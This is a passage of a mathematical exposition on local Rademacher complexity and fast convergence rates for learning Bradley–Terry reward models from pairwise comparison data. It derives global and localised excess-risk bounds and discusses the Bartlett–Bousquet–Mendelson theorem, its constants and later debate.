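# Local Rademacher complexity and fast rates in learning reward models from comparison data

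## Rewards from comparisons, and why the standard bound gives only 1/√n

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to each possible response to a prompt, so that responses people like better get higher scores. Developers seldom have such scores to learn from, so they use comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Fitting a reward model to many such choices is the first stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the second stage, developers train the language model (the "policy") to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

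For the first stage, statistical learning theory bounds the gap between the expected loss of the fitted reward and the lowest expected loss in the candidate class, as a function of the number n of comparisons. The textbook argument gives a bound of order 1/√n. A sharper argument uses only the candidates close to the best one and can bring the bound near 1/n. *Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) gives the general form of this argument. Shrinking the bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many comparisons at the 1/√n rate, but only ten times as many at the 1/n rate.

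### Comparison data and the Bradley–Terry model

Each record contains a prompt x, two responses a and a′, and a label y, which is +1 if the person preferred a and −1 if the person preferred a′. The basic theory treats the n records as independent draws from one distribution, but data collected in practice can violate this assumption. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and every pair in a ranking became a comparison. Each prompt therefore produced 6 to 36 comparisons, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as highly correlated.

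The usual model of how people choose is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. In its original form each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Taking logarithms turns the ratio of strengths into a difference. With the reward s(x,a) as the log-strength of response a, the model reads

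Pr(a beats a′) = σ(s(x,a) − s(x,a′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function.

A reward difference of 0 gives a preference probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

Write g(x,a,a′) = s(x,a) − s(x,a′) for the reward difference. Because 1 − σ(g) = σ(−g), the model's probability for the label that the person actually gave is σ(yg), whichever label it was. Maximum likelihood therefore minimises the average of

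−log σ(yg) = log(1 + e^(−yg)),

which is the logistic loss. At g = 2, a label that agrees with the reward costs 0.13 and a label that disagrees costs 2.13. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, minimises the same loss. As Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, the reward is then a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the probability under a fixed reference policy. The statistical theory is the same for both methods.

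Now add to the reward any term b(x) that depends on the prompt alone. The term cancels:

[s(x,a) + b(x)] − [s(x,a′) + b(x)] = s(x,a) − s(x,a′).

No number of comparisons can determine b. The InstructGPT team had to set the zero point separately, by shifting the reward so that demonstrations written by labelers scored 0 on average. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that a prompt-only term such as b does not change the optimal policy under the usual training objective, which rewards high scores and penalises Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy. Under the optimal policy, the probability of response a is proportional to π_ref(a|x)·exp(s(x,a)/β), where π_ref is the reference policy and β is the weight of the penalty. The factor exp(b(x)/β) cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1.

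The statistical analysis therefore depends on the difference class G, the set of reward differences g that the candidate rewards produce, which can be much smaller than the class of rewards. In the extreme case where the candidates are all functions of the form s(x,a) = b(x), the reward class is enormous but G contains only the zero function. For a linear reward s(x,a) = w·φ(x,a), with φ a vector of features, the difference is w·(φ(x,a) − φ(x,a′)), so any feature that depends only on the prompt cancels.

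For each member of G, the differences around any three responses to one prompt sum to zero, so it can't represent a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The best member of G may therefore not match the true preferences, however large the network is. The problem is well specified if some reward in the class produces the true preference probabilities.

The whole theory also requires that |g| ≤ M for every g in G. Wills and colleagues ensure this by clipping the scores.

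### Excess risk and the Rademacher average

Let ℓ(g) be the loss log(1 + e^(−yg)) on a comparison. For any function f of a comparison, let Pf be its expectation on a new comparison and Pₙf its average over the n records. The next three definitions follow *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026), which states them for general losses. The risk of g is Pℓ(g), and g° is the member of G with the lowest risk. The empirical risk minimiser ĝ is the member of G with the lowest average loss Pₙℓ(g). The excess risk is Pℓ(ĝ) − Pℓ(g°).

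Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the risk equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true preference probability and the model's probability. If the true probability is 0.75 and the model's is 0.70, the divergence is about 0.006, so an excess risk of a few hundredths is a visible error and a guarantee of 0.1 is weak. The excess risk also leaves out the error of g° itself. Wills and colleagues keep separate terms for what the network cannot approximate and for what no reward can represent, and neither term shrinks with more comparisons.

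The remaining ingredient is a measure of how rich a class is relative to n records. Attach to each record a random sign ξᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of everything else. The Rademacher average of a class F is

R(F) = E sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ ξᵢ f(Zᵢ),

where Zᵢ is the i-th record. In words: flip a coin for each record, find the member of F that best matches the coins, and average its correlation with them. A class that can match pure noise well can also overfit well.

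Suppose the longer response always comes first in the record and exceeds the other by one unit of length. The class has two candidate rewards, length and minus length, so g equals +1 on every comparison or −1 on every comparison. With n = 2, length has correlation 1 with the random signs (+,+), and minus length has correlation 1 with (−,−). Both have correlation 0 with the two mixed patterns. The Rademacher complexity is the average of the larger correlation over the four patterns, which is ½. With only one candidate it would be 0. Adding two candidates with values (+1,−1) and (−1,+1) would raise it to 1, since every sign pattern would then have a perfect match. With the original two candidates, it falls to 0.08 at n = 100 and is approximately 0.8/√n for large n.

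### The global bound, step by step

The derivation starts with an inequality that involves no probability at all. Because ĝ has the lowest average loss on the records, Pₙℓ(ĝ) ≤ Pₙℓ(g°). Adding the non-negative quantity Pₙℓ(g°) − Pₙℓ(ĝ) to the excess risk gives the basic inequality:

Pℓ(ĝ) − Pℓ(g°) ≤ (P − Pₙ)(ℓ(ĝ) − ℓ(g°)).

The right-hand side is the error in the sample estimate of one expected loss difference. This would be an ordinary sampling error if ĝ were a fixed function, but ĝ depends on the same records, and fitting tends to select functions whose sample loss is low by chance.

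A crude solution is to bound the term with ĝ by its supremum over all g in G. The term with g° has mean zero because g° is fixed, so the expected excess risk is at most E sup (P − Pₙ)ℓ(g).

Symmetrisation then turns this supremum into a Rademacher average. Let P′ₙ be the average over a second, independent set of n records. Its expectation is P, so replacing P by P′ₙ inside the supremum cannot decrease the expected supremum. The supremum is now that of (1/n) Σ [ℓ(g)(Z′ᵢ) − ℓ(g)(Zᵢ)]. Swapping Zᵢ and Z′ᵢ does not change the joint distribution, so multiplying each bracket by a random sign ξᵢ does not change the expectation. Splitting the bracket gives two terms with the same expected supremum, so the result is at most 2R(ℓ∘G), where ℓ∘G is the class of losses of members of G.

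Contraction removes the loss from the bound. The slope of log(1 + e^(−u)) lies between −1 and 0, so the loss is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes by more than its argument does. By a theorem of Ledoux and Talagrand, which Bartlett and colleagues quote, applying such a function cannot increase the Rademacher average. This still holds with the label y inside the loss, because ξᵢyᵢ is again a fair random sign. Hence R(ℓ∘G) ≤ R(G). Many papers then use R(G) ≤ 2R(S), where S is the class of rewards. Bounds for S are easier to find, but this step discards the benefit of the cancellation. In the example with s(x,a) = b(x), R(G) is zero and R(S) can be large.

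So far the bound holds on average over datasets. Concentration makes it hold for nearly every dataset. When |g| ≤ M, the loss takes values in an interval of width exactly M, and replacing one record moves the supremum of (P − Pₙ)(ℓ(g) − ℓ(g°)) by at most 2M/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which controls any function that no single record can move far, then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess risk ≤ 2R(G) + M√(2 log(1/δ)/n).

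Wills and colleagues use the same argument but bound the deviations in both directions, so their bound has 8R(S) where this one has 4R(S).

For a linear reward with ‖w‖ ≤ W and feature differences of length at most D, the Rademacher average is at most WD/√n. A bound in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) contains a similar term, 2W/√m for m training examples. If WD = M = 2, preference probabilities can range from 0.12 to 0.88. With 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the standard bound is then 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09. Reducing it to 0.009 takes a million comparisons.

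The slow rate looks even worse when converted into errors in the reward itself. Pukdee and colleagues use a global Rademacher average to bound the mean squared error of the learned reward differences when the true reward lies in the class. A squared error of order 1/√n means a typical error of order n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 at 10,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. If the squared error were of order 1/n, the typical error would be 0.01.

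### Where the global bound is wasteful

In the earlier example of two length rewards with n = 100, if people follow the Bradley–Terry model with g° = +1, they prefer the longer response with probability 0.73. The fit picks the wrong candidate only if at least half of the 100 labels favour the shorter response. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of that is below 1 in 40,000. The wrong candidate has an excess risk of 0.46, so the expected excess risk is less than 0.00002. The global bound on the same expectation is 2R(G) = 0.16.

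The discrepancy arises because the supremum includes the candidate "minus length", which the data rule out almost at once. R(G) does not involve the labels, so the bound would be 0.16 even if people had chosen by coin flip. Bartlett and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm will probably pick functions with small error, which form only a small subset of the class, and that global averages do not reflect this.

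A better estimate of R(G) cannot help either. If a class contains two functions whose root-mean-square distance on the records is d, then its Rademacher average on those records is at least d/√(8n). (The length rewards with n = 2 have d = 2 and attain this value, ½.) The global average is therefore of order 1/√n or larger for any class with two candidates whose distance does not shrink as n grows. *The Statistical Complexity of Early-Stopped Mirror Descent* (2020) gives this limit as one of the main reasons why researchers developed localised versions. Because the lower bound is proportional to d, restricting the supremum to candidates within a small distance of g° would make the bound shrink with that distance.

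The deviation term M√(2 log(1/δ)/n) is a second source of the 1/√n rate, and it would remain even if R(G) were zero. It comes from McDiarmid's inequality, which uses only the largest change one record could cause, not the typical spread of the losses. A fast-rate proof has to replace both this term and the R(G) term.

### Why 1/n is possible

A thought experiment in van der Laan's guide isolates the mechanism. Pretend that the fit returned a fixed function g, chosen without looking at the data, that still satisfied the basic inequality. Call its excess risk E, and let v be the standard deviation of the loss difference ℓ(g) − ℓ(g°). The right-hand side of the basic inequality is then an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so its typical size is v/√n. Up to constants,

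E ≤ v/√n.

Treating v as a constant gives the slow rate again. But v is not a constant: when g is close to g°, the two losses nearly agree on every comparison and their difference has little spread. Suppose the spread is at most the square root of the excess risk, v ≤ √E. Then

E ≤ √(E/n), so √E ≤ 1/√n, and hence E ≤ 1/n.

A small excess risk implies a small spread, which reduces the sampling error. The smaller sampling error in turn forces the excess risk lower, until the two balance at 1/n.

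The supposition is reasonable for a loss with curvature, because near g° the excess risk grows with the square of the distance from g°, while the spread of the loss difference grows only in proportion to the distance. In the length example with g° = 1, a candidate with g = 1.4 has an excess risk of 0.0147 and a spread of 0.177. At g = 1.2, the spread halves to 0.089 and the excess risk falls to about a quarter, 0.0038. In both cases v² is close to 2E. The general requirement, v² ≤ B·E for some constant B, is a form of the Bernstein condition. Under this condition, the heuristic becomes E ≤ B/n.

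The condition can fail, and then 1/√n may be the best possible rate. Suppose the only candidates are +1 and −1, n = 100, and people prefer the longer response with probability 0.55. The candidates then differ in risk by only 0.10, and the fit, with ties broken at random, picks the wrong one about one time in six, so the expected excess risk is roughly 0.016. If the difference in risk shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as n grows, so does the expected excess risk. The two candidates have nearly equal risk but are far apart as functions, so the spread stays near 1 however small the excess risk becomes. *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition* (Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius, 2022) describes the same limit for squared loss, where a method that must return one of finitely many candidates cannot, in general, beat 1/√n.

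The thought experiment is also unrealistic because the real ĝ depends on the data. Accounting for this requires a bound that holds for all g at once but is tighter for g near g°. Van der Laan points out that the rate 1/n is then generally unattainable for rich classes, and that the achievable rate depends on how complex the class remains near g°.

Localised analyses of reward learning already exist. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) states its guarantees in terms of a localised Rademacher complexity. Lee and colleagues use a fixed-point argument for learning from differences of numerical rewards with squared loss. If the true reward matches one of finitely many candidates up to a term that depends only on the prompt, their bound on the squared error of the rewards, centred within each prompt, is of order log(number of candidates)/(number of prompts), with no 1/√n term.

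The classical proof, as both van der Laan and Kanade and colleagues outline it, keeps the beginning of the global argument and changes what follows. For comparison data the work falls into this order:

1. Write down the basic inequality, exactly as before.
2. Prove the variance condition for the loss and the class at hand. Without it, a small excess risk does not place ĝ near g°, and the later steps have nothing to work on.
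3. Replace McDiarmid's inequality by Talagrand's, whose main deviation term depends on the variance. If every loss difference under consideration has variance at most r, that term is √(2r log(1/δ)/n), which is itself of order 1/n once r is.
4. Bound the Rademacher average of only those members of G within radius r of g°, as a function ψ(r).
5. Find the radius at which ψ(r) = r. This fixed point, r*, sets the rate.

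## The Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson theorem and what it requires

The last three steps of the classical proof don't depend on the data being comparisons. Bartlett and colleagues carry them out once, for any class of functions that meets four requirements. To get a bound for a new loss or a new class, one then only needs to check the requirements and compute r*.

### The four requirements

The theorem applies to a class F of functions of a single record. For reward learning, F contains the loss difference f = ℓ(g) − ℓ(g°) for each g in G. Pf is then the excess risk of g, and Pₙf is its estimate from the data.

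The records must be independent draws from one distribution, because symmetrisation and Talagrand's inequality both use independence.

The functions must also be bounded, with all their values in an interval of length H. When |g| ≤ M, every loss difference lies between −M and M, so H = 2M.

The next requirement is the variance condition. There must be a functional T, which assigns a non-negative number to each f, and a constant B such that

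Var f ≤ T(f) ≤ B·Pf for every f in F.

T can be any convenient upper bound on the variance. If T is the variance itself, B must be about 2 for the candidate g = 1.4 in the length example, as before. The squared distance P(g − g°)² is also an upper bound because the logistic loss is 1-Lipschitz, but here it is about five times the variance, so B must be about 11. It is still the usual choice because it does not involve the labels.

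Finally, the user must supply a function ψ that lies above the local Rademacher complexity:

ψ(r) ≥ B·R{f in F : T(f) ≤ r} for every r ≥ r*.

This ψ must be sub-root, a condition on its shape that guarantees exactly one fixed point r*.

### A concentration inequality with the variance in it

The main probabilistic tool is Theorem 2.1 of the paper. Suppose every f in F has variance at most r, and write t = log(1/δ). Then for any α > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

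sup over f in F of (Pf − Pₙf) ≤ 2(1 + α)R(F) + √(2rt/n) + H(1/3 + 1/α)t/n.

The deviation term in the global bound, M√(2t/n), is 0.05 for M = 2, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. If the variances are at most r = 0.01, the theorem's square-root term is 0.0024 and its last term, with α = 1, is 0.0016.

The proof starts from Bousquet's version of Talagrand's inequality. Let V be the supremum on the left. With probability at least 1 − δ, V exceeds its mean EV by at most

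√(2rt/n + 4Ht·EV/n) + Ht/(3n).

Since the square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, we can separate out the term √(2rt/n). The remaining root is at most α·EV + Ht/(αn), by the inequality 2√(uv) ≤ αu + v/α with u = EV and v = Ht/n. Symmetrisation then bounds EV by 2R(F).

This inequality is no better than McDiarmid's simpler one on the whole of F, because some candidates are far from g° and r is therefore a constant. The gain comes from applying the theorem to a subset of F, or to a rescaled copy of F in which every function has small variance.

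Bartlett and Mendelson (2006), in *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, point out that bounds of this kind hold in almost identical form without Talagrand's inequality, with the same rate but a worse constant. The inequality usually improves the dependence on the failure probability δ from a power of 1/δ to log(1/δ), but it also restricts the theory to bounded functions.

### Sub-root functions and the fixed point

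A function ψ on [0, ∞) is sub-root if it is non-negative and nondecreasing, and ψ(r)/√r is nonincreasing for r > 0. This means ψ grows no faster than √r.

Any such ψ, unless it is zero everywhere, is continuous and has exactly one positive fixed point, r*. The ratio ψ(r)/r strictly decreases because it is the product of ψ(r)/√r, which never increases, and 1/√r, which strictly decreases. The ratio is above 1 for small r and below 1 for large r, so it equals 1 only at r*, and r ≥ ψ(r) exactly when r ≥ r*. In practice, we can therefore bound r* from above with any r that satisfies r ≥ ψ(r), without solving ψ(r) = r exactly.

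The standard example is ψ(r) = √(dr/n). Setting ψ(r) = r and squaring gives dr/n = r², so r* = d/n.

This ψ comes from linear rewards with d features. In coordinates where the d feature differences are uncorrelated and have mean square 1, a difference of two members of G with mean square at most r has a coefficient vector of length at most √r. Averaging the feature differences over the sample with random signs gives a vector whose typical length is √(d/n). The correlation between the difference of the two members and the signs is at most the product of the two lengths, √(dr/n).

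More generally, if ψ(r) = r^p/√n, the fixed point is n^(−1/(2(1−p))). For p = 0, the local average does not shrink with the radius, and the rate is the slow 1/√n. For p = 1/4, the rate is n^(−2/3). The sub-root condition allows p up to 1/2, where the rate is 1/n.

Koltchinskii (2006), in *Local Rademacher Complexities and Oracle Inequalities in Risk Minimization*, gives a heuristic for why the bound is a fixed point. Ignore constants and take B = 1. Initially, we know only that the excess risk is at most 1, so ĝ lies in the ball of radius r = 1, and the concentration inequality on that ball bounds the excess risk by ψ(1). Then ĝ lies in the smaller ball of radius ψ(1), and the same argument on that ball gives ψ(ψ(1)). With d = 50 and n = 10,000, the successive bounds are 1, 0.071, 0.019, 0.0097 and 0.0070, and they converge to r* = 0.005. Each round adds another δ to the failure probability,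 but Bartlett and colleagues show that each round also at least halves the logarithm of the ratio between the current bound and r*, so few rounds are needed.

### The star hull

The local Rademacher average of a class need not itself be sub-root. With the two length rewards and g° = +1, the class F contains only the zero function and the loss difference for "minus length". That difference equals the label y, which is +1 or −1, so its mean square is 1. With T(f) = Pf², the ball contains only the zero function for r below 1, and the local average is 0. At r = 1 the average jumps to 0.04 (for n = 100), so it is not sub-root, because a sub-root function cannot jump upwards.

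The remedy is to add all the shrunken copies of each function. The star hull of F around zero is

star(F, 0) = {αf : f in F, 0 ≤ α ≤ 1}.

In the example, the star hull contains αy for every α between 0 and 1. The ball of radius r now contains √r·y, and the local average is 0.04√r up to r = 1, which is sub-root.

The same holds generally if T(αf) ≤ α²T(f), as is the case for Pf². For radii r₁ < r₂ and fixed random signs, let f be the function in the larger ball that correlates best with the signs. Multiplying f by √(r₁/r₂) keeps it in the star hull, puts it in the smaller ball, and reduces its correlation by the same factor. So the average at r₁ is at least √(r₁/r₂) times the average at r₂, which is the sub-root property.

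A star hull is larger than the original class, but usually not by much. Combining a cover of F at radius ε/2 with a grid of about 2/ε values of α gives a cover of the star hull at radius ε. The logarithm of the number of balls is then only about log(2/ε) larger than for the cover of F.

### The theorem

Theorem 3.3 says that, under the four requirements, for any K > 1 and with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

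Pf ≤ (K/(K − 1))·Pₙf + c₁K·r*/B + (11H + c₂BK)t/n.

The constants depend on which class ψ covers:

| ψ(r) is at least | Extra condition | c₁ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B·R{f in F : T(f) ≤ r} | none | 704 | 26 |
| B·R{f in star(F, 0) : T(f) ≤ r} | T(αf) ≤ α²T(f) | 6 | 5 |

A companion inequality bounds Pₙf by (K + 1)/K times Pf plus the same two terms.

The empirical risk minimiser has Pₙf ≤ 0, so we can drop the first term from the bound. We can then take K as close to 1 as we like, so the excess risk is at most about c₁r*/B plus a term of order t/n.

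The radius r measures variance, and dividing by B converts it into risk. Suppose the local average is √(dr/n). Then ψ(r) = B√(dr/n), its fixed point is B²d/n, and the bound on the excess risk is of order Bd/n. The earlier heuristic for a fixed function gave B/n, so the bound for a d-dimensional class is larger by a factor of d.

### How the proof works

Fix a radius r ≥ r*. The class F contains functions with variance far above r, to which Theorem 2.1 does not usefully apply, so the proof first scales them down.

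The proof reweights the class by dividing each f by 4^k, where k is the smallest of 0, 1, 2, … with T(f) ≤ 4^k·r. Functions with T(f) ≤ r stay the same. For the others, dividing by 4^k divides the variance by 16^k, which brings it below r. Theorem 2.1 then applies to the reweighted class, with r under the square root.

We still need to bound the Rademacher average of the reweighted class, which we do by peeling. We split F into an inner ball, where T(f) ≤ r, and shells, where T(f) lies between 4^j·r and 4^(j+1)·r for j = 0, 1, 2, and so on. The inner ball contributes at most ψ(r)/B to the average. In shell j, the reweighting divides every function by at least 4^j, so the shell contributes at most ψ(4^(j+1)·r)/(4^j·B).

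Because ψ is sub-root, ψ(4^(j+1)·r) ≤ 2^(j+1)·ψ(r), so shell j contributes at most 2^(1−j)·ψ(r)/B. The shells together contribute at most 4ψ(r)/B, and adding the inner ball brings the bound to 5ψ(r)/B. If ψ grew in proportion to r, every shell would contribute the same amount, and the sum would grow with the number of shells.

To solve for r, we use the bound ψ(r) ≤ √(r·r*) for r ≥ r*, which also follows from the sub-root property. Let V be the largest value of Pf − Pₙf in the reweighted class. Collecting terms gives V ≤ A√r + C, where A is of order √r*/B + √(t/n) and C is of order Ht/n. The right-hand side grows like √r, so it is below r/(4BK) for large enough r, and the smallest such r is of order B²K²A² + BKC.

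For f in the inner ball, Pf ≤ Pₙf + r/(4BK), which is the desired bound. For any other f, undoing the division gives Pf ≤ Pₙf + 4^k·V. Since k was the smallest possible, 4^k is less than 4T(f)/r, so the error term 4^k·V is below T(f)/(BK). The variance condition bounds this by 1/K of the excess risk Pf, and moving Pf/K to the left-hand side produces the factor K/(K − 1).

The star-hull version avoids shells by rescaling each f that has T(f) > r by the factor r/T(f). The rescaled function lies in the star hull and inside the ball of radius r, so a single local average, ψ(r)/B, is enough for the whole class. The factor 5 becomes 1, and because A enters squared, this change accounts for most of the drop from 704 to 6.

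Exact constants require redoing the final algebra, because the last line of the printed proof has C where the line before it has 2C. Restoring the factor does not change the rate, but it turns 11 into about 21. The same arithmetic for the star hull gives about 7 and 6.4 instead of 6 and 5.

### The form used for prediction

Corollary 5.3 applies the theorem to loss differences. It replaces the abstract requirements on F by three conditions on the loss and on the class of predictors, here G:

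1. Some g° in G attains the lowest risk.
2. The loss is L-Lipschitz in the prediction. For the logistic loss, L = 1.
3. There is a constant B ≥ 1 with P(g − g°)² ≤ B·(Pℓ(g) − Pℓ(g°)) for every g in G.

The paper asks for the first and third conditions under every probability distribution, but the proof uses only the distribution that produced the data.

Let ψ be a sub-root function with ψ(r) ≥ BL·R{g in G : L²P(g − g°)² ≤ r}. If the functions in G take values in [−1, 1], then for any r ≥ ψ(r), with probability at least 1 − δ,

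excess risk ≤ 705·r/B + (11L + 27B)t/n.

The proof takes T(f) = L²P(g − g°)². Condition 2 makes this an upper bound on the variance, and condition 3 bounds it by the excess risk. The contraction inequality then replaces the Rademacher average over loss differences with one over G, so the loss no longer appears in the complexity term. For logistic loss and |g| ≤ M, applying Theorem 3.3 directly gives the same bound with 22M in place of 11L.

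The constant 705 comes from the 704 in Theorem 3.3, with K slightly above 1. Bartlett and colleagues say that it would be 7 if they could use the star-hull version, but the loss class is generally not star-shaped even when G is convex, because shrinking g towards g° doesn't shrink the loss difference by the same factor.

The difference matters at realistic sample sizes. The curvature of the logistic loss at g = ±2 implies that B is roughly 20. With B = 20 and a linear reward with d = 10 and M = 2, the corollary bounds the excess risk at 10,000 comparisons by 14, although no loss difference can exceed 2. The global bound for the linear class with WD = M = 2 was 0.09. The fast bound falls more quickly, but it drops below the global one only at about 260 million comparisons. With the star-hull constants, it would do so at about 50,000, provided the local average is equally small for the star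 hull. The corollary as printed is therefore best read as a statement about rates.

### What remains without the variance condition

Some variance condition always holds. If a loss lies between 0 and 1, its square is at most the loss itself, so Var ℓ(g) ≤ Pℓ(g). One can then apply Theorem 3.3 to the losses instead of the loss differences, with B = 1 and no assumption on the distribution. Theorem 5.2 states the result. With L* for the lowest expected loss in the class and c for a constant, with high probability,

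Pℓ(ĝ) ≤ L* + c(√(L*·r*) + r*).

If L* = 0, the excess risk is of order r* and the rate is fast. If L* is positive, the term √(L*·r*) dominates, and r* = d/n gives an excess risk of order √(d/n).

The factor K/(K − 1) slows the rate. Pₙℓ(ĝ) is now close to L*, not below zero, so the factor adds about L*/(K − 1) to the bound. Increasing K shrinks this term but increases the complexity term c₁K·r*. The best compromise is K − 1 = √(L*/r*), which makes both terms of order √(L*·r*).

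For comparison data, L* is never zero, because the logistic loss on any record is at least 0.13 when |g| ≤ 2. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model and prefer the better response with probability 0.73, even the true reward has an expected loss of 0.58. Ignoring constants and the rescaling of the loss to [0, 1], d = 10 and n = 10,000 give r* = 0.001 and √(L*·r*) = 0.024. A fast rate for reward models therefore has to come from loss differences, and so from condition 3.

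### Where the parts came from

Most of the ingredients of the theorem existed by 2004, and the introduction of the 2005 paper describes the earlier work it builds on. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2000), in *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning*, used the data to compute Rademacher averages over a shrinking sequence of balls, each containing only functions with small empirical loss. Their analysis assumed that some function in the class has zero loss. Their later work with Bousquet removed this assumption, but the balls were still centred on the zero function, so the fixed point could not be expected to go to zero when the best loss was positive.

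Massart (2000), in *Some applications of concentration inequalities to statistics*, worked with loss differences instead. The paper includes the variance condition, the sub-root property and a bound of the form c(r* + t/n). But users had to find ψ from prior knowledge of the class, such as its metric entropy, and could not compute it from data. Mendelson had given a similar analysis for noiseless labels and introduced the star hull.

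In *Complexity Regularization via Localized Random Penalties*, Lugosi and Wegkamp (2004) wanted to choose among several classes of classifiers using a penalty that reflected only the plausible part of each class. They computed the Rademacher average at a single scale, over a ball of functions whose empirical loss was close to the lowest. They set the scale using a global quantity, the number of distinct labellings the class can produce on the sample. They describe this as conceptually simpler than iterating over many scales. But Bartlett and colleagues point out that the ball admits functions with up to 16 times the lowest empirical loss. Its radius therefore does not shrink to zero when the best loss is positive.

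The 2005 paper combined Massart's loss differences with Rademacher averages computable from data. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson describe the second part of Theorem 3.3 as new, as far as they know. Before that result, sub-root functions were obtained from global information such as Dudley's entropy integral. With the star hull, the local Rademacher average is itself a valid choice of the sub-root function ψ. The paper also proves versions of both main bounds in which the data determine every term.

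### Whether a fixed point is the right measure

Koltchinskii's 2006 paper was the written form of a lecture, and the *Annals of Statistics* printed it with several discussions and a reply. Its general bound assumes neither T nor B. For each level e, it takes the set of functions with excess risk at most e and measures two things: the diameter D(e) of the set, and the largest sampling error φ(e) that one should expect for a difference between two of its members. The bound on the excess risk is, up to constants, the fixed point of

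φ(e) + D(e)√(t/n) + t/n.

Under the variance condition, D(e) is at most 2√(Be), which gives a bound of the earlier kind. If the class has two minimisers that are far apart, as with the two length rewards when people choose at random, D(e) does not shrink with e. Koltchinskii notes that the bound is no longer tight in this case.

Bartlett and Mendelson asked in their discussion whether fixed points give the correct rate when the variance condition does hold. They first sharpened the definition by replacing the ball with the set of functions whose excess risk is exactly r, and let ξ(r) be the expected supremum of Pf − Pₙf over this set. For a star-shaped class that satisfies the variance condition, the excess risk is at most the larger of a term of order t/n and the smallest r with ξ(r) ≤ r/4. This r is never larger than the corresponding fixed points in Koltchinskii's paper.

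Even the sharpened version can be far too large. Bartlett and Mendelson's *Empirical minimization* (2006) gives an example in which the class is star-shaped and its functions are bounded by 1 and satisfy Pf² ≤ 2Pf. For every sample, some function in the class has expectation 1/4 and sample average 0, so the fixed point is 1/4 for every large n. Yet with high probability the empirical minimiser has an expectation of at most 1/n.

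The fixed point and the minimiser differ because they depend on different features of ξ. Among functions with expectation r, the lowest sample average is about r − ξ(r). This is smallest at the r that maximises ξ(r) − r, so the minimiser's expectation is close to that r. The fixed-point bound depends instead on the level above which ξ(r) is small compared with r. In the example, functions with expectation 1/4 can have a sample average of 0, but the minimiser is a function with expectation near 1/n, because some of those have a lower sample average.

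Bartlett and Mendelson acknowledge a serious drawback of the sharper quantity, that nobody can estimate it from function values on a finite sample. Two classes can look identical on every finite sample even though the minimiser's expectation is typically a constant in one and of order 1/n in the other. *On the Optimality of Sample-Based Estimates* (Bartlett, Mendelson and Philips, 2010) examines what one can learn about this rate from data.

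Koltchinskii had already doubted in the lecture paper whether the gap occurs in real learning problems. *Rejoinder* (Koltchinskii, 2006) adds that thin slices seldom help in applications, and that the fixed-point definition is "much more practical" because one can estimate it.

The theorem gives an upper bound on excess risk, so a small r* guarantees that a reward model's excess risk is small, but a large r* does not prove that the model fits poorly, as the example shows.

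Two further points from the discussion matter for comparison data. Blanchard and Massart objected that the constants in such bounds are too far from optimal for practical model selection. Koltchinskii accepted the criticism and expected better constants in time. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis considered ranking, where the loss is averaged over pairs of observations, so the terms are not independent. They recovered many of the excess risk bounds using concentration inequalities for such averages, but bounds computable from data remained a challenge.

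### The critical radius

Wainwright's 2019 book and van der Laan's guide state the result in a slightly different form. The radius is now a root-mean-square distance ρ instead of a squared distance r. Let R(ρ) be the Rademacher average of the functions in a star-shaped class whose root mean square is at most ρ. The critical radius is the smallest ρ with

R(ρ) ≤ ρ².

Setting r = ρ² turns this into the fixed-point equation without the factor B. The sub-root property then requires R(ρ)/ρ to be nonincreasing. If R(ρ) = ρ√(d/n), the critical radius is √(d/n), and its square is the familiar d/n.

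Van der Laan's main theorem applies this to the star hull of the loss differences, after subtracting each function's mean. If the loss is at most M′ in absolute value, with M′ ≥ 1, and the variance condition holds with constant B ≥ 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

excess risk ≤ C·B·(ρ² + M′²·log(1/δ)/n),

where C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. The proof bounds the sampling error of every loss difference at once, by a multiple of vρ + ρ² plus deviation terms, where v is the standard deviation of that loss difference. Substituting v ≤ √(B·E), with E the excess risk, gives an inequality of the form E ≤ √(B·E)·ρ + ρ². The solution is at most of order Bρ². This route is shorter than peeling and easier to adapt, but it gives no numbers.

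The two forms can also scale differently with B. For a d-dimensional class, both give Bd/n. For a richer class with local average r^(1/4)/√n, both give the rate n^(−2/3), but the critical-radius bound multiplies it by B, while the 2005 form multiplies it by only B^(1/3) because B is inside ψ when we solve for the fixed point. With B = 20, these factors are 20 and about 2.7.

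## Choosing the loss and checking the variance condition

The choice of loss affects the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues mainly through the variance constant B in P(g − g°)² ≤ B × excess risk. B is 1 for squared loss, but for logistic loss it grows exponentially with the range of the reward differences. For pair accuracy, the share of comparisons that a reward orders correctly, such a constant exists only if the labels satisfy a further assumption.

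### The curvature of the logistic loss

The squared distance P(g − g°)² bounds the variance of a loss difference, so to verify the variance condition we only need a lower bound on the excess risk in terms of the same distance.

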